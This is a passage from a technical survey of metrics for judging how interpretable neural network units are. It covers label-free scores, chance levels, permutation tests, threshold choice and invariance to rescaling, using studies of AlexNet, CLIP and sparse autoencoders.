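| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 93.5% for the widest gap and 79.0% overall.

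The score clearly orders neurons whose scores are far apart. For gaps below 0.1, people agreed with the score on 56% of 126 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance because the margin of error is about 9 points. The overall figure also overstates the agreement for ordinary pairs, because Pach and colleagues balanced the sample across gap sizes. In the typical SAE mentioned above, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, so many randomly chosen pairs would differ by less than 0.2, a range in which people and the score agreed 56–66% of the time.

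The annotators also had a narrower task than the participants in the psychophysical study. They compared how uniform two sets of images looked, and did not have to predict what else would activate the neuron. Their judgments therefore link high MonoSemanticity scores to image sets that look alike, while the psychophysical results link high machine interpretability scores to units whose response people can predict.

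*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a similar approach with a wider set of measures, and compares them with human perception in user studies. Its "clarity" measure is meant to capture how easily a person can see the common theme in a unit's example images. Other measures cover whether the examples contain several distinct meanings, how similar two units' concepts are, and how redundant a set of units is.

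### The choice of similarity measure

A label-free score replaces the list of concepts with a similarity measure. Critics see this as moving the problem to the choice of measure, which determines what shared properties count. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses a geographic version of the MonoSemanticity score, in which two places a distance $d$ apart have similarity $\exp(-d/500\text{ km})$. A latent that is active on airports worldwide could score high when similarity comes from an image encoder and close to 0 on the geographic version. Neither result is wrong, but a reader needs to know which similarity measure was used.

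Scores differ greatly even between two general-purpose image encoders. The original neurons in CLIP's last layer average 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP. For the typical SAE, the averages are 0.19 and 0.61. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to point in roughly the same direction. In its tests, the mean cosine similarity of two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. MonoSemanticity scores rose in the same order, whichever network the SAEs explained.

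Much of this difference is an offset that a researcher can remove. A unit that is equally active on every image scores the encoder's mean similarity, $u$. Rescaling the score to $(\text{MS}-u)/(1-u)$ turns the SAE's 0.19 and 0.61 into about 0.18 and 0.25, if the original neurons' averages are used to estimate $u$. Pach and colleagues also found evidence that the encoder affects comparisons less than absolute scores. SAE latents scored higher on average than the original neurons with both encoders, and the table above shows nearly equal agreement with people. But the same gap in scores corresponds to different levels of agreement on the two scales. Agreement reached 93% at gaps of 0.2–0.3 when they grouped the pairs by CLIP scores, compared with gaps of 0.5–0.6 when they used DINOv2 scores.

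A subtler risk arises if the encoder is the network under study. An SAE latent is active when the network's vector for an image points partly along a certain direction, so the images that activate it must be somewhat similar in that network's own space. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which applies the score to vision SAEs, notes that Pach and colleagues' main results avoid this by measuring similarity with a different encoder from the one their SAEs explain.

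### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński's solution is the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which uses no outside encoder. It is named after Amos Tversky, whose psychological model treats two objects as similar if they share many features and differ in few. Here the features of an image are the SAE latents active on it. A latent counts as active if its value exceeds its mean on the training data.

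Let $B_n$ be the set of latents active on image $n$, and $A_k$ the set of images on which latent $k$ is active. The score of latent $k$ is the mean overlap over pairs of images in $A_k$:

$$\text{TMS}_k = \underset{i,j \in A_k,\; i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\; \frac{|B_i \cap B_j|}{|B_i \cup B_j|}$$

This is the IoU of two sets of latents. Tversky's model allows different weights for the features that only one object has, but Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and water, the two share three of five latents, so the overlap is 0.6. Filus and Pokuciński estimate the mean overlap from up to 1,000 random pairs. The score lies between 0 and 1, but typical values are low. One of their SAEs had a mean of 0.084.

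They computed the Tversky score for 54 SAEs trained on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, using natural photographs. Its rank correlation with the MonoSemanticity score across latents was 0.50–0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62–0.82 for BLIP2 and 0.22–0.90 for CLIP. The correlation was generally highest for DINOv3, the least anisotropic encoder, which fits their claim that the encoder distorts the MonoSemanticity score. But they don't compare the Tversky score with human judgements, so where the two scores differ, the evidence for the Tversky score is mainly example images. In one example, a DINOv3 latent active on animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of only 0.05, but its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a less mixed latent.

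The score depends on the context in which a concept appears. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to score well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. By the same reasoning, a latent for the colour red would score badly even if it were active on every red object and nothing else, since red cars, apples and curtains have little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński describe the score as most useful for natural images, where concepts tend to appear in consistent surroundings. They also suggest checking the variance of the active images' vectors in case latents are active together for no good reason.

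Sparsity also affects the score directly. Latent $k$ is active on both images of every pair, so the overlap is never 0. If each image activates $m$ latents and the pair shares only $k$, the overlap is $1/(2m-1)$, which is 0.053 for $m = 10$ and 0.008 for $m = 64$. In one of the two types of SAE trained, those with about ten active latents per image scored highest. Some of that advantage may come from this minimum overlap, but the minimum is too small to explain high scores.

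### Beyond the strongest activations

Most of the evidence for label-free scores concerns extreme activations. Klindt and colleagues' index uses five images, and the standard psychophysical task draws references and queries from the ends of the activation range. The MonoSemanticity score covers the whole dataset, but Pach and colleagues' annotators saw only the top 16 images. Participants can therefore do well even if their idea of what the unit responds to is too broad. The common check of a label against a unit's top images has the same problem.

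Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. They kept the same reference images but took the queries from less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. This small change sharply reduced the share of correct answers, and with synthetic reference images participants were close to guessing. The share fell further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy at the extremes didn't necessarily stay easy, so the standard score is a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

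One could argue that the harder task is unfair, because moderate activations could reflect a different behaviour that the reference images don't show. Zimmermann and colleagues reject this because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since two concepts can produce overlapping ranges of activation without creating two peaks. They also defend the task by arguing that it closely resembles how researchers interpret units in practice. It does, but this means it shares the weaknesses of that practice.

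### Units that respond to several concepts

Label-free scores disagree most clearly about polysemantic units. Suppose a channel responds equally to wheels and faces, and the similarity is 0.9 between two images of the same kind and 0 between a wheel and a face. About half of all pairs are of the same kind, so the MonoSemanticity score is 0.45. A channel for a single loose concept, whose images all have a similarity of 0.45, gets the same score. If only a tenth of the first channel's active images were faces, its score would be 0.74, so a rarer second meaning is easy to miss.

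The wheel-and-face channel could get a perfect score in the psychophysical task. The reference images show both wheels and faces, so a participant who then sees a face beside a landscape will choose the face. The machine score is also high, at about 0.94 if all the weakly activating images are unrelated to everything else, compared with 0.996 for a channel that responds only to wheels. These high scores are appropriate if the goal is to predict when the channel is active, but they mislead someone who wants to use it as a wheel detector.

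Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes each feature has its own unit. They take participants' better-than-chance results as a sign that this assumption isn't entirely misguided, but they don't rule out that networks spread features over many units. Klindt and colleagues examined this possibility by adding the activations of two neurons. For most pairs, the sum scored lower than the better neuron alone, but for a good fraction it scored higher, so a low score for a single neuron can mean that its concept is clear only in combination with another neuron.

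## What the ends of the scale and the chance level mean

A score of 0.8 means different things on different scales. For an ROC area or the psychophysical task, guessing gives 0.5. For IoU, it gives almost 0, and for the MonoSemanticity score it gives whatever similarity the encoder assigns to two random images. Everyone who proposes a metric wants readable endpoints, but that covers three separate demands:

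- a bounded range
- a top score that only a perfect detector can reach
- a known chance level, the score to expect from a channel unrelated to the concept.

The criterion that Losch and colleagues set covers the two ends of the scale but not the chance level. It requires 0 to mean that no alignment is possible, but the score for no alignment isn't always the lowest one. Suppose a channel is less active on every sky pixel than on any other pixel. Its ROC area for "sky" is 0, yet its low activity identifies sky perfectly. An ROC area of 0.5 means no relation. With IoU, 0 means no overlap, but an unrelated channel usually overlaps the concept a little and so scores above 0.

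### Range, top and chance for each metric

Let $p$ be the concept size and $q$ the share of places where the channel is active. If the channel's activity is unrelated to the labels, the expected share of places that are both active and labelled is $pq$. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, with 100 active and 100 labelled, the expected overlap is 1 pixel, which gives an IoU of 1/199, or about 0.005. The ranges below largely follow the definitions that Oikarinen and colleagues list. The chance values follow from the formulas, assuming a large dataset and a concept and threshold fixed in advance.

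| Metric | Range | What earns the top score | Unrelated channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 to 1 | exact match | $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ |
| Precision | 0 to 1 | no activity outside the concept | $p$ |
| Recall | 0 to 1 | activity on the whole concept | $q$ |
| IoU | 0 to 1 | exact match | $pq/(p+q-pq)$ |
| F1 | 0 to 1 | exact match | $2pq/(p+q)$ |
| Balanced IoU | 0 to 1 | exact match | below 0.5 |
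| AUiC | 0 to 1 | every channel matches a concept exactly | 0 |
| Unique detectors | 0 to the number of channels or concepts, whichever is smaller | as many distinct concepts as possible above the pass mark | depends on the pass mark |
| $S^1$ | 0 to the number of directions | every direction matches exactly | sum of the chance IoUs |
| $S^2$ | 0 to the number of directions or concepts, whichever is smaller | exact matches with as many distinct concepts as possible | sum of one chance IoU per distinct concept |
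| Pearson and Spearman correlation | −1 to 1 | one value with the concept, one lower value without it | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | one positive value with the concept, zero without it | $\sqrt{pq}$ for two-valued channels |
| ROC area | 0 to 1 | every place with the concept outranks every place without it | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | 0 to 1 | as for the ROC area | about $p$, or $q$ with activity as truth |
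| Mean activation difference | unbounded | no top score | 0 |
| Simulation score | −1 to 1 | predictions rise and fall exactly with activations | 0 |
| Detection and fuzzing accuracy | 0 to 1 | the judge is always right | 0.5 with equal numbers of both answers |
| Psychophysical score | 0 to 1 | participants are always right | 0.5 |
| Machine interpretability score | 0 to 1 | references clearly favour the right query | about 0.5 |
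| MonoSemanticity score | −1 to 1 | all active images have vectors in the same direction | the encoder's mean similarity |
| Tversky score | 0 to 1 | all active images activate the same latents | slightly above the overlap of random images |

Most of these metrics are bounded, but fewer reach their maximum only when a channel matches a concept perfectly. A channel active only on a single wheel pixel still has a precision of 1 for "wheel", and a channel active everywhere has a recall of 1 for every concept. Even fewer metrics have the same chance level for every concept. A precision of 0.1 is 100 times chance for a concept that covers 0.1% of pixels, but no better than chance for one that covers 10%.

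AUiC does well on all three demands, though a score of 0 does not always mean chance level. An unrelated channel adds nothing to AUiC, because its balanced IoU stays below 0.5 at any threshold, but some related channels add nothing either. For example, if a two-valued channel is active on 10% of the pixels and a concept also covers 10% of the pixels, then 10% of the active pixels would carry the concept by chance. Even if 25% do, the balanced IoU is only 0.49, so the channel contributes 0.

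Some formulas, including precision and correlation, also give a dead channel no score because they reduce to zero divided by zero. Researchers have to assign a value or leave the channel out, and they should say which they did.

### Counts and degrees of alignment

Losch and colleagues object that a layer can score 1 on Network Dissection even if every channel barely passes the threshold. One can reply that Bau and colleagues reported a count of distinct concepts and never meant it as a degree of alignment. Losch and colleagues themselves describe Network Dissection as a method for counting the channels that can be assigned to a concept. Their own criterion requires a score of 1 to mean perfect overlap, but they later say that an AUiC of 1 means all channels can be identified. The share of channels above Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 would satisfy that second definition.

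The reply is fair as far as the count goes, but it doesn't justify calling every passing channel a detector. Still, a match that passes the 0.04 mark is probably not random. Bykov and colleagues worry that the small positive IoUs that Network Dissection often reports could be due to chance. But a channel active on 0.5% of pixels and unrelated to a concept has an expected IoU of at most 0.005, whatever the concept's size. The pass mark is at least eight times that, so passing it is reasonable evidence of some relation. That evidence is weaker than it looks because Network Dissection picks each channel's best match from 1,197 concepts, a problem discussed below.

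### The same units under different measures

Gale and colleagues measured how much the choice of scale matters. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored randomly chosen units in its last three hidden layers: 233 in the last convolutional layer (conv5), and 2,738 and 2,239 in the two fully connected layers after it (fc6 and fc7), where each unit gives one value per image. The concepts were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The measures included:

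- **Top-60 precision**, the largest share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75.
- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity**, which compares the unit's mean activation on one class with its mean on all other images.
- **Localist selectivity**, which asks whether every image of a class activates the unit more than any other image does. The answer is yes or no.
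- **Recall at perfect precision**, the share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from outside the class.
- **Maximum informedness**, the recall minus the share of other images that are active, at the class and threshold where this difference is largest.

The last two come from signal detection, which counts hits and false alarms.

In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a mean activity selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that responds to Monarch butterflies. Its precision was 0.97 and its mean activity selectivity was 0.90, so by either measure alone it would seem to be a nearly perfect Monarch detector. But at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

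Another Monarch unit, in fc6, had a precision of 0.98, a mean activity selectivity of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82. The precision is high because 59 of the unit's top 60 images show Monarchs, but a threshold that selects only those 60 images includes just 5% of the dataset's 1,241 Monarch images. The unit was inactive on 72 Monarch images.

The two measures that give high scores also disagree with each other. The table shows the hidden unit that scored highest on each measure in each layer, with precision computed on the top 100 images:

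| Layer | Chosen for | Mean activity selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | selectivity | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5 | precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6 | selectivity | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6 | precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7 | selectivity | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc7 | precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across units, the correlation between precision and mean activity selectivity was 0.38. Neither had a correlation above 0.15 with maximum informedness.

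Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and mean activity selectivity give misleadingly high estimates and that signal-detection measures are better. Their evidence strongly supports the first claim, but the second needs some care because the signal-detection measures also disagree with each other. The highest informedness was 0.91, close to the top of the scale, yet they report a false-alarm rate above 99% for the same unit. This rate is the share of images activating the unit that don't show Monarchs, and their counts put it at no more than about 98%. It can't be the share of non-Monarch images that activate the unit, because an informedness of 0.91 limits that share to 9%. The false-alarm rate is so high mainly because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. The rarity of a class strongly affects this rate but doesn't affect informedness.

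The chance level also affects how to judge the "bus detectors" from Network Dissection. Gale and colleagues tested these channels on 100,000 images, of which 300 showed buses, so an unrelated channel would have a precision of 0.003. The best channel in VGG-16 reached 0.53 in its top 100 images. This is far above chance but also well short of a perfect score, and reporting only one of these comparisons would mislead. A GoogLeNet channel with an IoU of 0.11 for buses, well above the pass mark, had no buses in its top 100 images.

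Gale and colleagues suggest, as one reasonable minimum, that a unit called a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Precision and recall must then both exceed 0.5, so IoU must exceed 1/3 by the reciprocal formula given earlier. This is over eight times Network Dissection's cutoff.

### Why mean activity misleads

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted class-conditional mean activity selectivity from neuroscience. They average a unit's activity over the images of each class and compute

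$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activity across all other classes. They state what the endpoints mean: 0 if the average activity is the same for all classes, and 1 if the unit is active only for images of a single class. Both statements are correct for activations that are never negative. But a unit can be active only for one class and still miss most of that class.

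Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 5% of the images in a class and 0 on the rest of the class, and averages 0.005 on all other images. The class average is 0.5, so the selectivity is

$$\frac{0.5-0.005}{0.5+0.005} = 0.98$$

with a hit rate of only 5%. In the limiting case that Gale and colleagues constructed, a unit that is active on one image and silent on all others has a selectivity of exactly 1.

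Besides giving poor detectors near-perfect scores, selectivity can give a good detector a score near 0. If a unit has an activation of 0.9 on every image of one class and 0.8 on every other image, a threshold of 0.85 separates them perfectly, but the unit's selectivity is only (0.9 − 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06.

A unit can have high selectivity for one class and almost as high selectivity for another. One fc7 unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", and the most common class among its top images was "orangutan". On average over the fc7 units, the best class scored 0.848 and the runner-up 0.831. When a unit is inactive on most images, its average activation over the other classes is small, so several classes can exceed it by a wide margin.

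The labels were no more reliable. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each unit and asked people whether they could see a common object. At least 80% of viewers saw one for about 4% of the conv5 units, but the class with the highest selectivity never matched what people named. One unit's images looked like dogs, for example, but its class was "monitor". This result doesn't support the measure, though it covers only about 11 units, and generated images are an imperfect guide to what a unit does.

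Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index isn't a perfect measure of the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class scores low. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information. Gale and colleagues' results mostly concern the opposite problem, scores that are too high.

### The best of many concepts

The chance values in the table apply when someone picks the concept before looking at the scores. In practice, a channel's score is usually its best over a list of concepts, and the best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

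The ROC area makes this easy to calculate. If a channel is unrelated to a concept with $n_1$ positive examples, and negative examples are far more numerous, the area varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{12\,n_1}}$$

The standard deviation of an unrelated channel's area is 0.091 for a concept with 10 examples and 0.009 for one with 1,000. The highest of 729 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.15 standard deviations above the mean. Losch and colleagues used 729 Broden concepts. With that many concepts and 10 examples of each, an unrelated channel would therefore have a best area of about 0.79.

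| Positive examples per concept | 1 concept | 10 concepts | 100 concepts | 729 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

These figures are based on a normal approximation and the assumption that the concepts are independent. Real concepts overlap, so a list of 729 acts like a shorter list of independent concepts, and the true lift is somewhat smaller. The lift still affects every channel in a layer, so averaging over channels doesn't remove it. A study with a longer list or rarer concepts will report higher scores for the same channels.

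INVERT searches for the concept with the highest ROC area, which raises the chance level moderately. Its ImageNet classes have 50 images each, and the best of 1,000 such classes would reach an area of about 0.63 by chance. Bykov and colleagues report an area of 0.96 for one formula, which is well above that. Their uncorrected p-values are still weak evidence, because about seven of the 1,473 candidate concepts would have a p-value below 0.005 by chance.

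Searching for an activation threshold has a similar effect, since it also keeps the best of many scores. Tasks without a search avoid this problem. In the psychophysical task, for example, guessing gives 0.5 however many units researchers test.

### Measuring chance after a search

A permutation test estimates the chance level directly. Researchers keep the channel's activations but shuffle which inputs they belong to, then repeat the entire search for the best concept and threshold. If they do this $B$ times and $m$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

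$$\frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

Every repetition must include the search, because shuffling only the winning concept's labels would compare the best of 729 scores with single scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations this way. It treats label shuffling as one of several possible null models; another is randomising a network's weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which uncorrected tests found apparent activity in a dead salmon. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100.

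This limit matters when there are many channels. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 4,096 channels, it requires a p-value of about 0.000012 or less, and so at least 81,919 shuffles. Recording the highest score in the whole layer after each shuffle, and comparing every channel's score with those maximums, takes less computation. But even 1,000 shuffles of AUiC's largest case would require almost three billion threshold searches.

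Researchers also have to decide what to shuffle. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which concerns brain responses to natural stimuli, points out that every permutation procedure makes assumptions about the null hypothesis. It favours misaligning whole stimuli and responses. For activation maps, this would mean pairing each map with the labels of a different image. Shuffling individual pixels would break up the map's connected regions, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and ordinary channels would look significant.

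A simpler method is to choose the concept and threshold on one set of images and compute the score on another. An unrelated channel's expected ROC area is then 0.5 again, however long the list of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to find and evaluate an explanation. However, the held-out score is less precise for rare concepts. If a concept has ten examples and five go to each set, the standard deviation of the held-out area is 0.13. Held-out data therefore works better for comparing layers, where this noise averages out, than for judging one channel.

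The third remedy is to derive the chance distribution mathematically. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds to only one concept. The data came from emergency department visits, and the concepts were broad groups of diagnosis codes, such as transport accidents.

For each concept $j$, they rank all $N$ neurons by mutual information with it. If a share $\hat p_{ij}$ of neurons scores at least as high as neuron $i$, the neuron's surprisal and its selectivity among $C$ concepts are

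$$u_{ij} = -\log \hat p_{ij} \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} u_{ic}}$$

This selectivity is unrelated to the measure based on mean activity. If no neuron prefers any concept and the scores are independent, the surprisals follow an exponential distribution. Each selectivity then has a mean of $1/C$, and the chance of a value of at least $s$ is $(1-s)^{C-1}$, so no shuffling is needed. Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of the two p-values by $2NC$ to correct for testing two measures on every pair of neuron and concept.

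They examined the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks:

| Task | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The selectivity of 0.53 is many times the chance mean, but a search over so many pairs could easily produce it by chance, so the correction matters.

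Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption among their limitations. Neurons in one network influence each other, and diagnoses are related, so the true p-values could be quite different. Knauer and Rodner also note that surprisal has almost no influence on significance. The smallest share a neuron can have is $1/N$, and multiplying it by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is always above 1.

Knowing a metric's chance distribution doesn't give the top of its scale a useful meaning. Surprisal reaches its maximum of $\log N$, or 7.74 here, for whichever neuron has the highest mutual information with a concept, even if all the neurons are poor detectors. Selectivity can reach 1 for a neuron that ranks second to last for one concept and last for all the others.

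### Testing the endpoints

Once researchers know the chance level $s_0$ of a search, they can rescale a score whose maximum is 1 so that 0 marks chance:

$$s' = \frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Suppose the best ROC area for a channel is 0.85 on a list of 729 concepts. The rescaled score is 0.29 with 10 examples per concept and 0.68 with 1,000. Rescaling can't fix a metric such as precision, whose maximum is too easy to reach.

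A test with artificial channels could show which metrics have sound endpoints, without any new labelling. Researchers could use a concept's own labels as the channel, which should score 1. As they delete or add known shares of active pixels, the score should fall steadily. If they then pair the channel with the labels of other images, the score should drop to the stated chance level. Oikarinen and colleagues' test on neurons with known concepts doesn't replace this one, because it checks only whether correct pairs rank above incorrect ones, so a metric that gave every correct pair 0.051 and every incorrect pair 0.050 would pass perfectly.

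The planted test doesn't determine what the values in between should mean, because that depends on the metric's purpose. A score used to find channels that reliably detect a concept should depend on both hits and false alarms, as Gale and colleagues argue. If the score is used to show that a layer contains some trace of a concept, its distance from chance matters more than its distance from 1.

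## Whether scores can be compared across architectures and output distributions

Even a metric with clear endpoints can give two equally good channels different scores if their outputs follow different distributions. The second criterion that Losch and colleagues set is meant to exclude this, but "independent of the architecture" is too vague to test as it stands. A testable version is that the score should stay the same when a function $g$ changes a channel's values without changing what the channel distinguishes:

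$$s(g(a),c) = s(a,c)$$

The argument is strongest for scaling and shifting. Suppose the next layer multiplies a channel's value $a$ by a weight $w$ and adds a bias $\beta$. If the channel outputs $\lambda a + b$ instead, with $\lambda > 0$, the next layer can compensate exactly:

$$\frac{w}{\lambda}(\lambda a + b) + \left(\beta - \frac{wb}{\lambda}\right) = wa + \beta$$

Two networks can compute the same outputs from channels with different scales and offsets. A metric that scores these channels differently is measuring something that doesn't affect the outputs.

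A stricter requirement is that the score stay the same when any strictly increasing function, such as cubing, is applied to the channel's activations. The next layer usually can't undo cubing, but the order of the values doesn't change, so the channel can still separate the same places. This requirement suits a score for how well a channel could serve as a detector, but it is too strict for a score meant to reflect how strong the activations are.

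The formulas determine which metrics pass, if each place has a single value:

| Metric | Scaling | Shifting | Any strictly increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC and precision-recall areas that rank places by activation | yes | yes | yes |
| Spearman correlation | yes | yes | yes |
| IoU, F1 and balanced IoU at the best threshold; AUiC | yes | yes | yes |
| IoU and F1 with a fixed share of places active | yes | yes | yes |
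| Psychophysical and machine interpretability scores | yes | yes | yes |
| Pearson correlation, including simulation scores | yes | yes | no |
| Mean activation difference divided by the spread | yes | yes | no |
| MonoSemanticity score | yes | yes | no |
| Cosine similarity | yes | no | no |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity | yes | no | no |
| IoU with zero as the threshold | yes | no | only if zero stays zero |
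| Raw mean activation difference | no | yes | no |

Network Dissection's fixed top-0.5% cutoff passes all three columns. This helps explain the 2017 AlexNet result, in which batch normalisation reduced the number of matched concepts. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. If the multiplier is positive, this step alone can't change which positions are in the top 0.5%, so the drop is probably because the network learned different channels when trained with batch normalisation.

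### Adding a constant to the activations

When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of neurons trained to predict bird attributes, cosine similarity was the only metric whose result changed. It fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, or from 0.99 to 0.01 according to their text, which is a bad failure in either case.

The collapse occurs because the activations become nearly equal as the added constant grows, so the cosine with any concept approaches $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the concept size. Every neuron then gets almost the same score for a given concept, and the most common concept becomes the highest-scoring label for all of them.

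Shifting matters less for SAE latents, because zero means the latent is off and its mean activation is usually close to zero. If a binary latent and a concept each cover 1% of tokens and overlap on half of those tokens, the cosine is 0.50 and the correlation is 0.49. The test also covered only shifting. Multiplying each neuron's activations by a different constant would have changed the ranking for the raw mean activation difference, but not for cosine similarity.

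### Enlarged maps and softmax outputs

The last column of the table has two exceptions in practice. The first arises when researchers enlarge an activation map or reduce it to its average. Suppose two neighbouring positions have values of 0 and 4, so the point halfway between them gets 2. Elsewhere in the image, two neighbours both have a value of 2.5, so their midpoint is also 2.5. Squaring the original values before enlarging the map changes the midpoints to 8 and 6.25, which reverses their order.

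INVERT and CoSy average each map before they compute an ROC area, so squaring the map can change their scores, as the same numbers show. Taking the maximum of the map instead avoids this.

The second exception concerns functions that combine several channels. AUiC does not change under any increasing function of one channel, but a softmax divides each channel's exponential by the sum of the exponentials over all channels, so its output at a place also depends on the other channels there. With two channels, a value of 2 beside a 0 becomes 0.88, while a value of 3 beside a 5 becomes 0.12, so a softmax can reverse the order of a channel's values. This is why AUiC could change when Losch and colleagues added a softmax to their supervised layer, where it fell by two thirds.

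### Tied values

Many activation functions are not strictly increasing, because they map different values to the same output. ReLU, the most common one in image networks, sets all negative values to zero. The outputs of the unsupervised bottleneck are all 0 or 1. With so many ties, there may be no threshold that exactly 0.5% of values exceed.

A program will still return some threshold, usually the 99.5th percentile. The result then depends on whether a place counts as active when its value exceeds the threshold or when it merely reaches it:

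| Channel | 99.5th percentile | Active places if values must exceed it | Active places if values may equal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU output, positive on 0.2% of places | 0 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Output of 0 or 1, with 1 on 10% of places | 1 | 0% | 10% |

Each convention works for one channel and fails completely for the other. The rule that Oikarinen and colleagues use has the same problem, because it requires an exact share of inputs to be at or above the threshold. If that share is 5%, no threshold satisfies the rule for a neuron that is zero on 99% of inputs. Their ROC area handles ties better because it gives half credit to a pair of inputs with equal values.

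Ties probably explain why Network Dissection matched only 4 of 25 two-valued channels in the middle of PSPNet to concepts, while the method of Losch and colleagues matched 20. Channels that output 1 on fewer than 0.5% of places would not have this problem, which may explain the four matches.

This shows that the default settings don't suit outputs of 0 and 1. It is weaker evidence of how much an optimised threshold helps, because the two methods also differ in their measure (plain or balanced IoU), and the paper doesn't define when its own method counts a channel as assigned. The figure of 25 is also hard to check, since none of the bottlenecks described for that position has 25 channels. A small change to the default rule, such as treating every 1 as active, might have recovered many of the 20.

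### Fixed and optimised thresholds

Optimising the threshold may also help when ties play no part. Losch and colleagues compared their method with Network Dissection on a supervised bottleneck whose outputs are roughly normally distributed, so ties weren't a factor. They show four channels trained on a person's arm, eye, ear and back. Their method labelled these torso, head, head and torso, while Network Dissection labelled them leg, leg, torso and leg. The candidate labels didn't include eye, ear or back, so "head" and "torso" are sensible substitutes, but both methods missed "arm", which was available. Because these four channels were chosen as examples, they illustrate the benefit but don't show how large it is.

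A fixed share has the advantage of treating every channel the same way and giving each one a single mask for all concepts. But it assumes that the interesting values in every channel are the top 0.5%, which may suit a channel whose values have a long upper tail but not one whose values form two clusters.

An optimised threshold adapts to each channel and concept, but this also gives it more freedom to fit noise. For example, suppose a concept occurs in one of 100 images, and an unrelated channel has a different value on each image. With the top five images active, the concept is among them 5% of the time, and the IoU is then 1/5. The expected IoU is therefore 0.01. The best threshold instead lies exactly at the image with the concept. If that image has the $r$th highest activation, the IoU is $1/r$, and the average over all ranks is

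$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\right) \approx 0.052$$

The threshold search has raised the chance score fivefold. A channel that is 1 on five images and 0 on the others has only one threshold that separates any images, so searching leaves its expected IoU at 0.01. Optimising the threshold can therefore favour channels with many different values over channels with two, which is the kind of difference the criterion is supposed to exclude.

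The upward bias shrinks as the number of examples grows, and most segmentation datasets have millions of pixels. But neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so the number of images matters too. Cityscapes-Parts has only 100 images, and three of its 40 concepts appear in ten or fewer. Choosing the threshold on some images and scoring on others removes the bias and still lets the threshold adapt, so it is the better default if a dataset has enough examples of each concept.

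### The stability score depends on the scale

The stability score that accompanies AUiC lacks this invariance because its integral over thresholds depends on the distances between a channel's values as well as their order.

Suppose a concept covers 20% of places. A channel has a value of 1 on all of them, a value $v$ between 0 and 1 on another 20%, and 0 on the rest. Thresholds from $v$ upwards match the concept perfectly, so the best balanced IoU is 1. Thresholds below $v$ also let in the other 20%, which gives a balanced IoU of 0.625. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

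$$\Lambda = 0.625\,v + (1-v) = 1 - 0.375\,v \qquad S = 2\Lambda - 1 = 1 - 0.75\,v$$

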